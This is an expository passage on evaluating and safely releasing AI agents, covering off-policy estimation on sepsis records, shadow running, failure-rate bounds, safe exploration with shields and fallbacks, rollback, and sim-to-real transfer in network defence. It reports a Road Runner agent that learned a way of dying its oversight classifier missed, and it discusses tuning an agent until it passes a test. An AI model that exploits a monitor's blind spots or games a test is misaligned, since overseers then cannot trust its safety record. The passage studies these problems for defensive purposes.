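The weights multiply over a sequence of decisions, which makes estimates unstable when the two policies differ. If the new policy picks a single action in each situation, a patient's record counts only if the doctors chose that action at every step. If the doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time, independently at each of 13 steps, only about 1% of patients have a fully matching record (0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01).

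Gottesman and colleagues found this in sepsis records that grouped doses into 25 combinations, with a decision every four hours. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 counted towards the estimate for the learned policy. Their stays were also unusually short, at 3.7 intervals against a usual 13. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients counted. *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, a study of a sedative, reports effective samples of 3 out of 2,531 patients in one group and 8 out of 274 in another. It states that these samples are too small to judge the policy with reasonable certainty.

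Statisticians have ways to steady the estimates. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which adds some bias but greatly reduces variation. A doubly robust estimator adds a model of what each action leads to, and is unbiased if either the doctors' probabilities or the model is correct. Neither method was enough for the sepsis records. On a scale where death scored −100 and survival +100, the unweighted estimates of the learned policy fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. An estimate from a model alone was about 70, even though 50 would have meant that nobody died. One weighted estimator ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because it counted only patients whom doctors had considered well enough to leave untreated.

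Claims that an algorithm beats doctors need care when they are based on records. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) reports that a learned policy would greatly reduce deaths, and proposes a new estimator with lower variance. That estimator still cannot account for the reasons that doctors left out of the chart. A common but weak argument for these systems is that patients did best when their treatment happened to match the algorithm's advice. Nguyen and colleagues describe this result for the AI Clinician, a sepsis system whose developers used records of 96,156 patients. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern with their own learned policy, but also with a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. In all three cases, sicker patients had received larger doses and had died more often. The reviewers seem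 right to treat such policies as hypotheses until somebody tests them prospectively.

### Shadow running, step by step

Shadow running uses live data instead of old records. For example, when a customer's query slows down, the software around a database agent sends the agent the same alert that the administrator receives. The agent proposes adding an index. The software records the proposal, its time and the readings it was based on, and blocks the command. The administrator, who cannot see the proposal, restarts an overloaded server. Reviewers later compare the two choices.

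Hiding the proposal matters because an administrator who sees it might follow it, and the comparison would then measure the agent's influence as well as its judgment. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool in the British health service that ran with its output hidden from radiologists. The hospital staff used the results to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents.

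Medical researchers call shadow running a silent trial, and it can expose faults that tests on older data miss. *The silent trial* reports on a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants. Its score for telling affected infants from unaffected ones fell from 0.90 on older data to 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After corrections, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

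For agents that act in the physical world, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow running with tests in a sandbox, a computing environment whose files, network and credentials are restricted from outside the agent. Of the faulty upgrades detected, the sandbox caught 60% and shadow running caught the other 40%. Unstable retrying of failed steps appeared only under live timing, not in the sandbox. These percentages cover only detected faults, so they don't show how many both tests missed.

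At 9:05 the database agent receives new readings, taken after the administrator restarted the server and did not add the agent's index. If the agent now proposes something sensible, it is responding well to the administrator's decision, but this doesn't show what it would have done if its index had locked the table. From the first disagreement onwards, the agent sees the consequences of someone else's actions. A log of 50 proposals therefore contains 50 separate responses to situations an administrator created, rather than a 50-step run by the agent.

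Levine and colleagues present a result that shows how much this can matter. If a policy learns by copying correct actions and errs with probability ε in situations like those in its training records, the best general bound on its expected number of errors over *H* steps grows like *H*²ε. If its training also covers the situations it reaches by its own actions, the bound grows like *H*ε. With ε at 0.1% and *H* at 50, the two expressions equal 2.5 and 0.05 errors. These are worst-case figures for training, but the mechanism applies to testing too. One error can put the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it keeps making errors. In shadow running, the administrator's next action usually returns the database to a familiar state, which prevents these further errors.

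The limit is much less serious for a tool that makes one judgment per case, such as one that reads X-rays, because its reading of one patient's X-ray does not change the next patient's. It is more serious for a language-model agent that runs a command, reads the output and then decides what to do next. When the software blocks a command, it must either stop the agent there or give it a made-up output.

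Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *READY or Not*, which tests combinations of an agent and human reviewers. Developers can replay saved runs to compare rules for when to call a reviewer, as long as the reviewer only accepts or takes over finished work. If the reviewer's intervention changes what happens next, developers have to run or simulate each rule.

### What failure-free trials can establish

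Suppose the agent has gone through 3,000 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

Three thousand trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%, though the true rate may be far lower, even zero. At 10,000 actions a day, a 0.1% rate would mean about 10 failures daily. To rule out more than one failure a day, the developers would need about 30,000 failure-free trials, and to rule out more than one a year, about 11 million. Three thousand trials may be enough if a failure means a slow query, but they are far too few if it means losing the order history.

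A second calculation concerns long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently, and one failure spoils the task, the chance of completing 50 steps is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

To complete 99% of such tasks, the agent would need to succeed on about 99.98% of steps. An agent that notices and repairs its own errors can do better than this calculation would give. Dependence between steps can also raise or lower the success rate. Up to 99% of tasks could succeed if all the failures fall in the same few tasks, but only 50% would if no task contains more than one failure.

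The 3,000 trials may not be independent either. If the agent took 100 actions a night for 30 nights, and each night's actions shared the same load and software, the evidence may be closer to 30 trials than 3,000. The bound would then be about 10%. A fault that occurs at random about once a year has a 92% chance of not occurring during a 30-day test, however many actions the test includes.

Conditions also change after a test. Nguyen and colleagues cite a systematic review of 30 studies of sepsis prediction in hospitals, which found that performance was often worse after release than before, as clinical practice and patient data shifted. An attacker can deliberately make conditions differ from the test. If one malicious request in 100,000 would make the agent delete a table, random testing will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly.

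Each model update restarts the count of trials. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and its developers replace it every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does with Composer, each version takes about 2,080 actions and never reaches 3,000 trials. Controllers that retrain daily on live plant data have the same problem.

Developers can also make the figure unreliable by adjusting an agent until it passes a particular test. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that test scenarios stop being a clean measure of how an agent handles new situations once researchers have used the results to make changes. If developers adjust an agent between attempts at the same 3,000 cases and it has no failures on the twentieth, that result does not support a 0.1% bound on its failure rate.

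### What should justify each step towards release

A staged release orders these methods so that each covers some of what the previous one missed. The table lists reasonable conditions for moving to the next stage, but they are not an agreed standard.

| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Works on recorded or invented tasks, using a copy | It meets criteria set in advance, on cases that nobody used for tuning |
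| Simulator stress tests | Acts, and a simulated system responds, with injected faults | It recovers or stops safely after its own mistakes, in a simulator that reproduces known past failures |
| Replay | Receives past live inputs in their original order, including gaps and delays | Reviewers accept its disagreements with the people who acted; any estimate of its results rests on enough matching records |
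| Shadow running | Receives live inputs while software blocks its changes | It copes over a period that includes busy days and known seasonal changes, and leaks no data |
| Limited release | Acts on a small share of the work, with a tested way to undo changes | The upper bound on serious failures, from its own actions, is below a limit set in advance |
| Full release | Acts on all the work within its permissions | Monitoring keeps confirming the limit; a changed model goes back through earlier stages |

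The simulator comes early because it is the only stage before limited release in which the agent faces the consequences of a whole series of its own actions, though these may differ from the real ones. Replay and shadow running use real inputs but lack those consequences, so a good result in the simulator does not make up for a bad one in replay or shadow running, or vice versa. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* also puts deliberate attacks by people and programs before shadow running, and suggests turning the shadow records into tests for later versions.

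*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) gives organisations a checklist that includes testing the agent's procedure as well as its final answer, including which files it wrote and which records it changed. The checklist also includes keeping logs of the agent's runs for at least as long as the release takes. Without those logs, organisations can't trace a failure in limited release back to the step that caused it.

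Medicine has a stricter version of the path. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds two stages between the silent trial and routine use, first a study of how clinicians use the advice and then a randomised trial against conventional prescribing. The randomised trial addresses the confounding problem directly, because chance determines who gets the AI-assisted treatment, rather than a doctor's unrecorded impression. However, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that silent trials vary widely in method and that no formal guidance for them exists.

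Limited release also requires deciding how much human review to keep. Chatrath and colleagues use one set of cases to choose the rule that meets a reliability target with the least human review, then test it, without changing it, on cases they held back. They tried this with 16 agent systems that audited patient records, using 750 cases. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its audits and the second only 29.6%, presumably because the second's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. A company choosing between them on accuracy alone would have picked the first, which needs more supervision.

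The smaller a limited release is, the longer it has to last. If the database agent handles 1% of the eventual 10,000 actions a day, it needs 30 days without a failure to reach 3,000 trials. That record would still be consistent with up to about 10 failures a day at full release, so the company would do better to expand in steps and keep a person able to reverse the agent's changes.

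## Experiments on safe exploration during training

An agent in shadow running never acts, so shadow running can't show developers how much damage the agent would do while learning by trial and error. Researchers measure that by letting agents learn in games and simulators, where accidents do no real harm, and counting the accidents. They need separate counts for training and for the finished policy. An agent may crash a thousand times while it learns and then stop crashing. If a safeguard overrides an agent's dangerous actions during training, the agent may learn without crashing but then crash as soon as someone removes the safeguard.

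### A person who blocks, and a program that takes over

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on three Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). They defined one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty for each catastrophic action it proposed. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

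Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none during training and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000.

An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker did much worse. The agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by struggling with the second. After 16 million frames, it discovered that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The Blocker did not recognise the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The millions of nearly harmless frames had been poor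 evidence of what the agent would do later, because it was still searching for ways to score, including ones the Blocker would fail to recognise as dangerous.

Penalties alone were not enough either. A comparison agent that lost points for each catastrophe, but was never blocked, caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent with no oversight, yet it kept causing them. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier while learning new things. Even after the protected agent had mastered the game, it attempted a catastrophe about once every 80 episodes while it was still learning. When they stopped the learning and made the agent always pick its most probable action, the attempts fell to zero. The Pong agent was therefore safe without the Blocker only after it was frozen. This is a warning for products such as Cursor's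 Composer, whose developers keep training it after release.

The human labour is harder to fix. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person must spend as

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*,

where *t* is the time needed to judge one observation, *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to around 100,000. Had the researchers started with an agent that was already this careful, the same classifier would have taken 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, they estimate at least a year.

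These estimates may even make the method look better than it is, because in all three games a person could prevent the chosen catastrophes at the last moment. By contrast, a mistake that loses a point in Pong can come hundreds of frames before the loss, and an overseer would need real skill to spot it.

Recent work on physical robots tries to replace the person who intervenes during training. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learns tasks such as inserting a plug after a single human demonstration. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from the demonstrated path, a program usually steers it back. If the arm gets stuck near the object, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. After eight minutes of training, the arm inserted the plug in 50 out of 50 trials with this help switched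 off. A method that began with 20 demonstrations but had no interventions failed every trial. The trained policy clearly doesn't depend on the program, but its success rate doesn't measure how often the arm hit something while learning. *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second learning agent to intervene and keeps a human ready to take over from both.

### What the benchmarks count

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a shared set of simulated tasks for comparing how well agents avoid harmful mistakes while they learn. A robot earns reward for its task and incurs a separate cost when it does something unsafe, such as running into clutter. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises reward under a limit on cost, as the standard way to state the problem. According to Neurohive's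 *OpenAI Releases Safety Gym for Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithms they tested easily solved the simplest environments but could not solve the hardest.

Many researchers now use a successor called Safety Gymnasium. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the events that incur a cost in its tasks: touching or displacing a hazard, leaving a safe region, or exceeding a speed limit. Most of these are closer in severity to an agent running a slow query than to one deleting a database.

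Tightening the limit on safety cost does not reliably make an agent safer. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested a common algorithm that learns how heavily to penalize this cost, with limits of 25 and 2 per episode. The algorithm earned less reward and did worse on safety under the stricter limit.

A good final score can also hide unsafe behavior earlier in training. Suppose the limit is 20 per episode, and an agent incurs 40 in every episode for the first half of training and nothing afterwards, so its final policy has a perfect record. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures the average overshoot during training as a fraction of the limit. In this example, that fraction is 0.5. In one CRAX task, a simulated humanoid must move without going too fast. Every algorithm met the limit by the end of training, but all except one had exceeded it earlier.

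Finished policies can now achieve low costs in these simulators. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ran its finished policies 1,500 times in each of 11 environments, and the highest average cost in any of them was 0.03. Older algorithms were much less consistent. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts violations during training and reports that they become much rarer in the later stages, but on a live system the early violations would already have done damage.

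Safeguards that act during training address this more directly. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) put filters between the agent and the Safety Gymnasium tasks and found that even approximate filters could sharply reduce or eliminate violations during training. The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as agents trained with constrained algorithms. But a filter needs some prior knowledge of what is dangerous, and two studies from 2026 test different ways of supplying it.

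### Starting from a cautious policy

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a policy that is safe but mediocre. They train it in a simulator with randomly varied physics, or on old data, and penalise it wherever its predictions are uncertain. The learning agent then tries to improve on this cautious policy, which stays available as a fallback.

Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds up the cost so far in the episode and a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come. The agent may take its own action *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ only if

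*c*₍<ₜ₎ + γᵗ *Q*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) < *d*.

Here *c*₍<ₜ₎ is the cost so far, *d* is the limit, and γ is the discount factor. *Q* estimates the further cost if the agent takes this action and the cautious policy chooses every action after it. Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. If the agent has incurred a cost of 4 and *Q* is 5, the total is 9 and the agent may act. If it has incurred 6 and *Q* is 5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy acts instead.

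The pessimism comes from a learned model of the environment, made of several neural networks that each predict what will happen next. The algorithm raises an action's estimated cost when these predictions differ, so an unfamiliar action gets a higher estimate until the agent has more data about similar situations.

The agent does its bolder exploring inside this model, where it earns a bonus for visiting situations the networks are unsure about. An imagined episode ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from that point. The agent therefore learns to avoid needing the cautious policy if it can do better alone. When the researchers removed these early endings, the agent kept incurring high costs in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole and driving a race car.

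The researchers compared SOOPER with three other algorithms on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and the race car. Every algorithm started from the same cautious policy, which had trained under different physics from the test. Of the other three, SAILR also used a fallback policy, while two were standard constrained algorithms with no guarantee of safety during learning. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other algorithm that also stayed within the limit. SOOPER still met the limit when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1.

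Wendl and colleagues then trained the agent on a real remote-controlled car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and the controller issued commands 60 times a second. Over five repetitions, the agent ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy, and its measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. In a second version, the starting policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the agent again improved without exceeding the limit.

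This is unusually good evidence because it includes physical hardware and measures safety both during and after training. But the limit applies to expected cost, which the researchers generally estimated by averaging 128 runs, so a policy could pass even if some of its runs went badly. The car's cost also depends on its speed at impact, so a gentle bump counts for little. A database agent would most need limits on the probability of reaching particular dangerous states and the ability to learn without resets, both of which Wendl and colleagues leave to future work. The method also requires a starting policy that is actually safe in the live system, and the fallback stays on in the finished agent.

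### A shield built from a model that starts out empty

A shield with a correct model can rule out violations from the first step, but someone has to supply the model. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied agents that have to learn part of the model themselves. The agents know which states can follow each action but not how likely each state is. As an agent explores, a program counts the outcomes of its actions, estimates a range for each probability, and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

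In its standard form, the shield allows an action if the agent would still have at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows any action whose chance is within one percentage point of the best available. The shield must also handle uncertain estimates. For example, if an action's chance of disaster is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and allows it.

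The researchers tested 21 configurations 100 times each in five small simulated environments. The tasks were steering an aircraft clear of another plane, getting an ant past a predator, crossing ground full of sinkholes, choosing between a safe and a risky road, and visiting checkpoints near a gravity well.

For the first 1,000 episodes the robust shield had no data, so almost every action looked unsafe. It relied mostly on the fallback rule, which picks the least bad options using a nearly worthless estimate. In this state, a robust shield can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one nobody has tried. At the first update the shield changed so much that rewards dropped in three of the environments, and the agents had to adapt to the new restrictions.

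Caution early on could also prevent the agent from ever learning that a blocked action was safe. To avoid this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action 5% of the time. When they restricted random actions to permitted ones, agents tended to stop exploring after finding one acceptable route, and in the ant and gravity tasks they missed better ones. Unshielded random actions work in a simulator, but a company would be unlikely to let an agent run random commands on its customer records.

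During training, agents with the adaptive shield caused about as many violations in most environments as agents whose shield used the true probabilities. Unshielded agents generally caused more, even with a heavy penalty for each violation. After training, an unshielded policy in the gravity task ended in disaster in 99.2% of episodes, compared with 4.0% with the standard adaptive shield and 4.5% with the true probabilities. But the adaptive shield's policy earned 8.27 points, compared with 19.86 for the policy with the true probabilities.

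How far ahead the shield looks mattered a great deal. These results are for finished policies:

| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Two roads: reward | Two roads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.55 | 6.9% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% | 5.12 | 0.0% |

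The risky road takes 100 steps. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead let the agent choose it, and 40% of journeys ended badly, while one that looked 100 steps ahead kept the agent on the safe road. A reviewer who approves a database agent's commands one at a time could also fail to look far enough ahead.

More frequent updates did not solve the problem. Updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes in the aircraft task from 7.0% to 12.9%. In the gravity task, it lowered the share from 8.2% to zero, but the agent's average reward also fell from 12.92 to −2.32. The aircraft results also show how robust estimates can mislead. The agent visited its first tolerable route often, so the estimates for that route became precise, while those for untried routes stayed imprecise. The robust shield then kept the agent on the familiar route even if a safer one existed.

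### Making a language-model agent's mistakes reversible

In all these experiments, a failed episode ends and the next one starts afresh. A language-model agent that runs commands on a company's systems gets no reset unless somebody builds one. None of the experiments tests a built-in undo on such an agent, so the argument for one has to start from how the tools work.

A preview shows what a command would do before it runs. If the database agent proposes to merge 400 duplicate records and the preview lists 12,000, the administrator can stop the merge. Many databases can also run a command provisionally, show the result, and undo it. A preview can still mislead if the data changes before the real command runs, or if the command triggers something the preview doesn't cover, such as a message to another program.

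A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment, and rollback means restoring that state. With a snapshot, the agent can rebuild every index on a copy, measure the effect, and discard the copy. On the live database, rollback can undo a bad merge, but restoring the whole database to its state at noon also deletes every order customers placed after noon. If other programs have already used the bad data, as could happen with the drilling-sensor repairs at ExxonMobil, restoring one system leaves the errors in the others.

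Copies also help with the labour problem that Saunders and colleagues found. Suppose one command in 10,000 would destroy data, a reviewer needs 10 seconds to judge each command, and a classifier needs 120 examples of destructive commands, as many as it needed for the very simple catastrophe in Pong. Collecting those examples on the live system would take 12 million seconds of review, or 139 days without a break. Saunders and colleagues suggest gathering examples faster by using agents that seek out catastrophes, for instance in a simulation. On a disposable copy of the database, an agent could attempt hundreds of destructive commands in an afternoon. Saunders and colleagues also suggest holding back an unfamiliar action until a person has time to judge it, which is much more practical for a database command than for a moving car.

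How much rollback helps depends mainly on whether anyone notices the mistake in time. Let *p* be the chance that a command goes wrong, *D* the damage if it stays in place, *R* the cost of restoring the snapshot, and *q* the chance that somebody notices the mistake and rollback repairs it fully. The expected loss per command is

*p*[*qR* + (1 − *q*)*D*].

If a command has a 1% chance of causing damage (*p*), and the damage takes 1,000 hours to repair without rollback (*D*) or 2 hours with it (*R*), the expected loss without rollback is 10 hours per command. If rollback works in 90% of cases (*q*), the loss falls to about 1 hour. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% of mistakes that rollback doesn't repair, so making the restoration instant would hardly reduce it. Raising *q* to 99% would cut the loss to about 7 minutes. An experiment on rollback should therefore report *q* as well as whether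 the agent eventually completed its task.

For some actions *q* is zero. Suppose the agent emails 5,000 customers that their orders are cancelled. Restoring the mail server removes the company's copies, but the customers still have theirs, and the company can only send a correction. The agent may then send the message again, because the restored records don't show that it was sent. A preview would help, as would a queue that holds outgoing mail for ten minutes so that somebody can cancel it.

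A leaked secret is harder still to reverse. If the agent posts a database password on a public website, deleting the post does not delete the copies that others have made. Changing the password prevents further use, but an intruder may already have read private data. If the company then restores a snapshot from before the change, the leaked password may work again. A customer's medical history, unlike a password, cannot be changed after a leak. A leak can also happen without altering any records, so a gate that covers only changes to the database would miss it. The agent could practise on a copy that has invented customers and no outside connection, since restoring a snapshot of the company's own systems does not reverse a training run's effects on outside systems.

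## Experiments on moving agents from simulation to real systems

An agent that has practised on a simulated copy may find that the real system behaves differently. The difference between the agent's behaviour in simulation and on the real system is called the sim-to-real gap. Researchers have studied it closely in network defence, where an agent watches a company's computers for intruders and can shut a machine down or disconnect it from the others. The agent can hardly learn by trial and error on a working network, because mistaken shutdowns interrupt people's work.

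The environments researchers use instead vary widely in realism. A simulator is a program that represents the network abstractly, perhaps as a list of machines marked to show which ones the intruder controls. An emulated network runs real operating systems and software on virtual machines, while scripts play the users and the attacker. A production network has real users and real attackers. The networks that papers call "real" or "operational" are often emulated, and none of the network-defence experiments below took place on a production network.

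### Errors in the network and errors in the task

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 25 specialists to divide the gap between simulated and real systems into two parts. One part, the virtualisation gap, is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its users and attackers. An agent trained against an attacker that always takes the same route may learn to guard only that route. If the simulator has no users, the agent may learn to shut down half the network at the first alert, because doing so disrupts nobody.

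The modelling gap arises when designers turn network defence into a task that an agent can learn. They must decide what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how time is divided into steps, and what earns a reward. Some simulators show the agent which machines the intruder controls. Hicks and colleagues call this a "magic" observation, because a real defender gets only logs and alerts, many of them false. Many simulators also make the attacker and defender take turns, whereas a real intruder keeps working during the minutes it takes to restore a machine. If the reward deducts one point for restoring any machine, restoring an office laptop counts as much as restoring a central server.

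Training on a production network would remove the virtualisation gap, but a badly chosen reward would be just as bad there.

### A cyber-range trial with five human operators

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained autonomous defenders in a simulator and tested them in a cyber range, an emulated network for security exercises. The network, hosted on a platform run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency, has 37 virtual machines representing an organisation that buys spare parts and pays salaries. Scripted employees exchange emails and open files. In each run, an automated attacker has two hours to take over machines. Every 30 seconds the software checks for new alerts, and the defender can shut down a machine, block its traffic with other parts of the network, or wait.

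The defender's score counts both the machines it loses and the machines it disables. The cost at step *t* is

*r*(*t*) = Σ (*C* + *I*) + Σ *A*,

where the first sum covers the machines the attacker controls and the second covers the machines the defender has shut down. *C*, *I* and *A* are ratings from 1 to 5 for the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability on each machine. Blocking a machine's traffic costs half of *A*. The payroll server has ratings of 2, 5 and 5, so each step costs 7 if the attacker controls it, 5 if the defender has shut it down and 2.5 if the defender has blocked its traffic. Keeping it off for the full two hours, or 240 steps, costs 1,200.

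The learned agents each trained on 2 million simulated steps. At 30 seconds a step, that would have taken almost two years on the range. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) reports that training two such agents in the simulator took about two hours. One trained with perfect alerts and the other with noise, meaning that each possible alert had a 1% chance of being false and each real attack step had a 1% chance of going unnoticed.

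For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple policy that disables whatever an alert points to, and they also ran the attack with no defence at all. They completed 134 runs with these automated defenders, about 30 for each. Five people with experience of analysing logs then did the same job with the same two commands. Three of them faced a narrow attack that headed for the payroll server and ignored machines off its path, and two faced a wide attack that roamed more freely. These are the average costs with the scripted employees at work:

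| Defender | Narrow attack: total cost | Narrow attack: cost of defence | Wide attack: total cost | Wide attack: cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Hand-written policy | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
| Learned with perfect alerts | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Learned with noise | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

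Nyberg and colleagues conclude that the learned agents were more efficient overall than the hand-written policy. Their scores support this for the agent that trained with noise, which beat the hand-written policy against both attacks, with or without the employees. The agent that trained with perfect alerts did worse than the hand-written policy every time. It was good at keeping the attacker out, but against the wide attack its defence was as disruptive as keeping ten payroll servers off for the whole run.

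False alarms caused most of the agents' problems. The scripted employees' ordinary work set off alerts, and the agents responded by disabling machines that nobody had attacked. Against the narrow attack, adding the employees raised the total cost by 80% for the agent that trained with noise and roughly doubled it for the other two active defenders. Human defenders ignored most false alarms. Against the wide attack, they limited the attacker about as well as the most aggressive agent did, at less than a tenth of its defence cost.

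Doing nothing scored better than the hand-written policy in every condition. Against the narrow attack, it also scored better than every automated defender, and people only matched it. This partly reflects how the score weighs a breach against a shutdown. Based on the averages in the table, breaches would have to count about 3.4 times as much before the agent trained with noise did better than doing nothing against the narrow attack. A company that expects an intruder to steal its customer records might well weigh breaches that heavily, which would change its ranking of the agents.

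The human results come from only five people, whose total costs ranged from 2,372 to 3,497. They had a full dashboard of alerts, while the agents received a simplified record that sorted alerts into a few types, so the people may have done better partly because they had better information. The study did not test a person advised by an agent, so it can't show whether an advisory version would combine the agent's speed with the person's scepticism about alerts.

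### What the simulator predicted

The simulator scores show that a test can mislead when it leaves out one feature of the real system. With perfect alerts, the hand-written policy had the lowest average cost (6,147), and the agent trained with noise had the highest of the three active defenders (9,614). A developer who relied on that test would have rejected the noise-trained agent, which later did best on the range. With a 1% error rate, the simulator ranked the three active defenders in the same order as the range did, though their costs were close, from 60,355 to 62,453.

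Neither version predicted how well doing nothing would do on the range. Both gave it a penalty of about 81,000, by far the worst result. The simulated attackers probably had more time to spread, since those tests ran for at least 500 steps, compared with 240 on the range. The simulator also distributed false alerts evenly across the network, although in practice they clustered around the employees' machines. Its error rate was 1%, well below the 3.3% that the researchers measured on the range with the employees active.

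Some of the other mismatches were accidents. Through a virtualisation error, the attacker's starting machine lacked monitoring software, and nobody noticed until the evaluation was over. The defenders could never remove the attacker completely, although they could in the simulator. Other mismatches were modelling errors. The software treated every shutdown command as successful, but commands sometimes failed because a queue was full. An early version of the traffic block also cut off alerts from any machine the agent isolated, so the agent could no longer observe that machine.

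At one stage the attack program stopped working properly, and the researchers took the lack of damage as a sign that their defenders were succeeding. They found the fault only when they ran the attack with no defence and it still did little damage. Afterwards they began each day with an undefended run. Anyone testing a safeguard could take this easy precaution, because a safeguard will always appear to work when there is nothing for it to stop.

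The range did not include an attacker that adapts to the defender. In the simulator, Nyberg and colleagues tested one trained with reinforcement learning, and every defender did significantly worse against it.

### Transfer between simulators

A policy may fail in a new environment only because the environment describes the same situation differently. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) tested this in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* with agents that attack networks. Companies can use such agents to look for weaknesses in their own defences. The researchers trained the agents in one simulator, CyberWheel, and ran them in two others without retraining.

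In NetSecGame, the more similar of the two, random actions won 0.2% of runs. The trained policy won 13.5% when the researchers passed its inputs and outputs across without translation, and 47.4% when they used a hand-built translation between the simulators' observations and actions. When they added a neural network that makes observations from the two simulators statistically similar, the policy won 45.2%. They emphasise that this network narrowed the gap between the policy's scores in the two simulators from 51.7 points to 15.3. But the gap narrowed because the score in the original simulator fell from 99.1% to 60.5%, while the score in the new one did not improve.

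The network made a much bigger difference in CyberBattleSim, whose observations are less like CyberWheel's. The policy won none of 20 runs with the hand-built translation alone, but all 20 when the network was added. Without the network, it in effect did nothing, because the same position in its list of inputs now meant something else. The problem was how observations were modelled, so making the simulated machines more realistic would not have fixed it.

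The evidence on emulation is much thinner. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred policies and a policy native to the emulator used each type of action. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix, the transferred policies scored 0.085 and 0.087, and an untranslated policy scored 0.111. However, two agents can use the same mix of actions on different machines and get very different results. Saika and colleagues leave a full test in emulation to later work.

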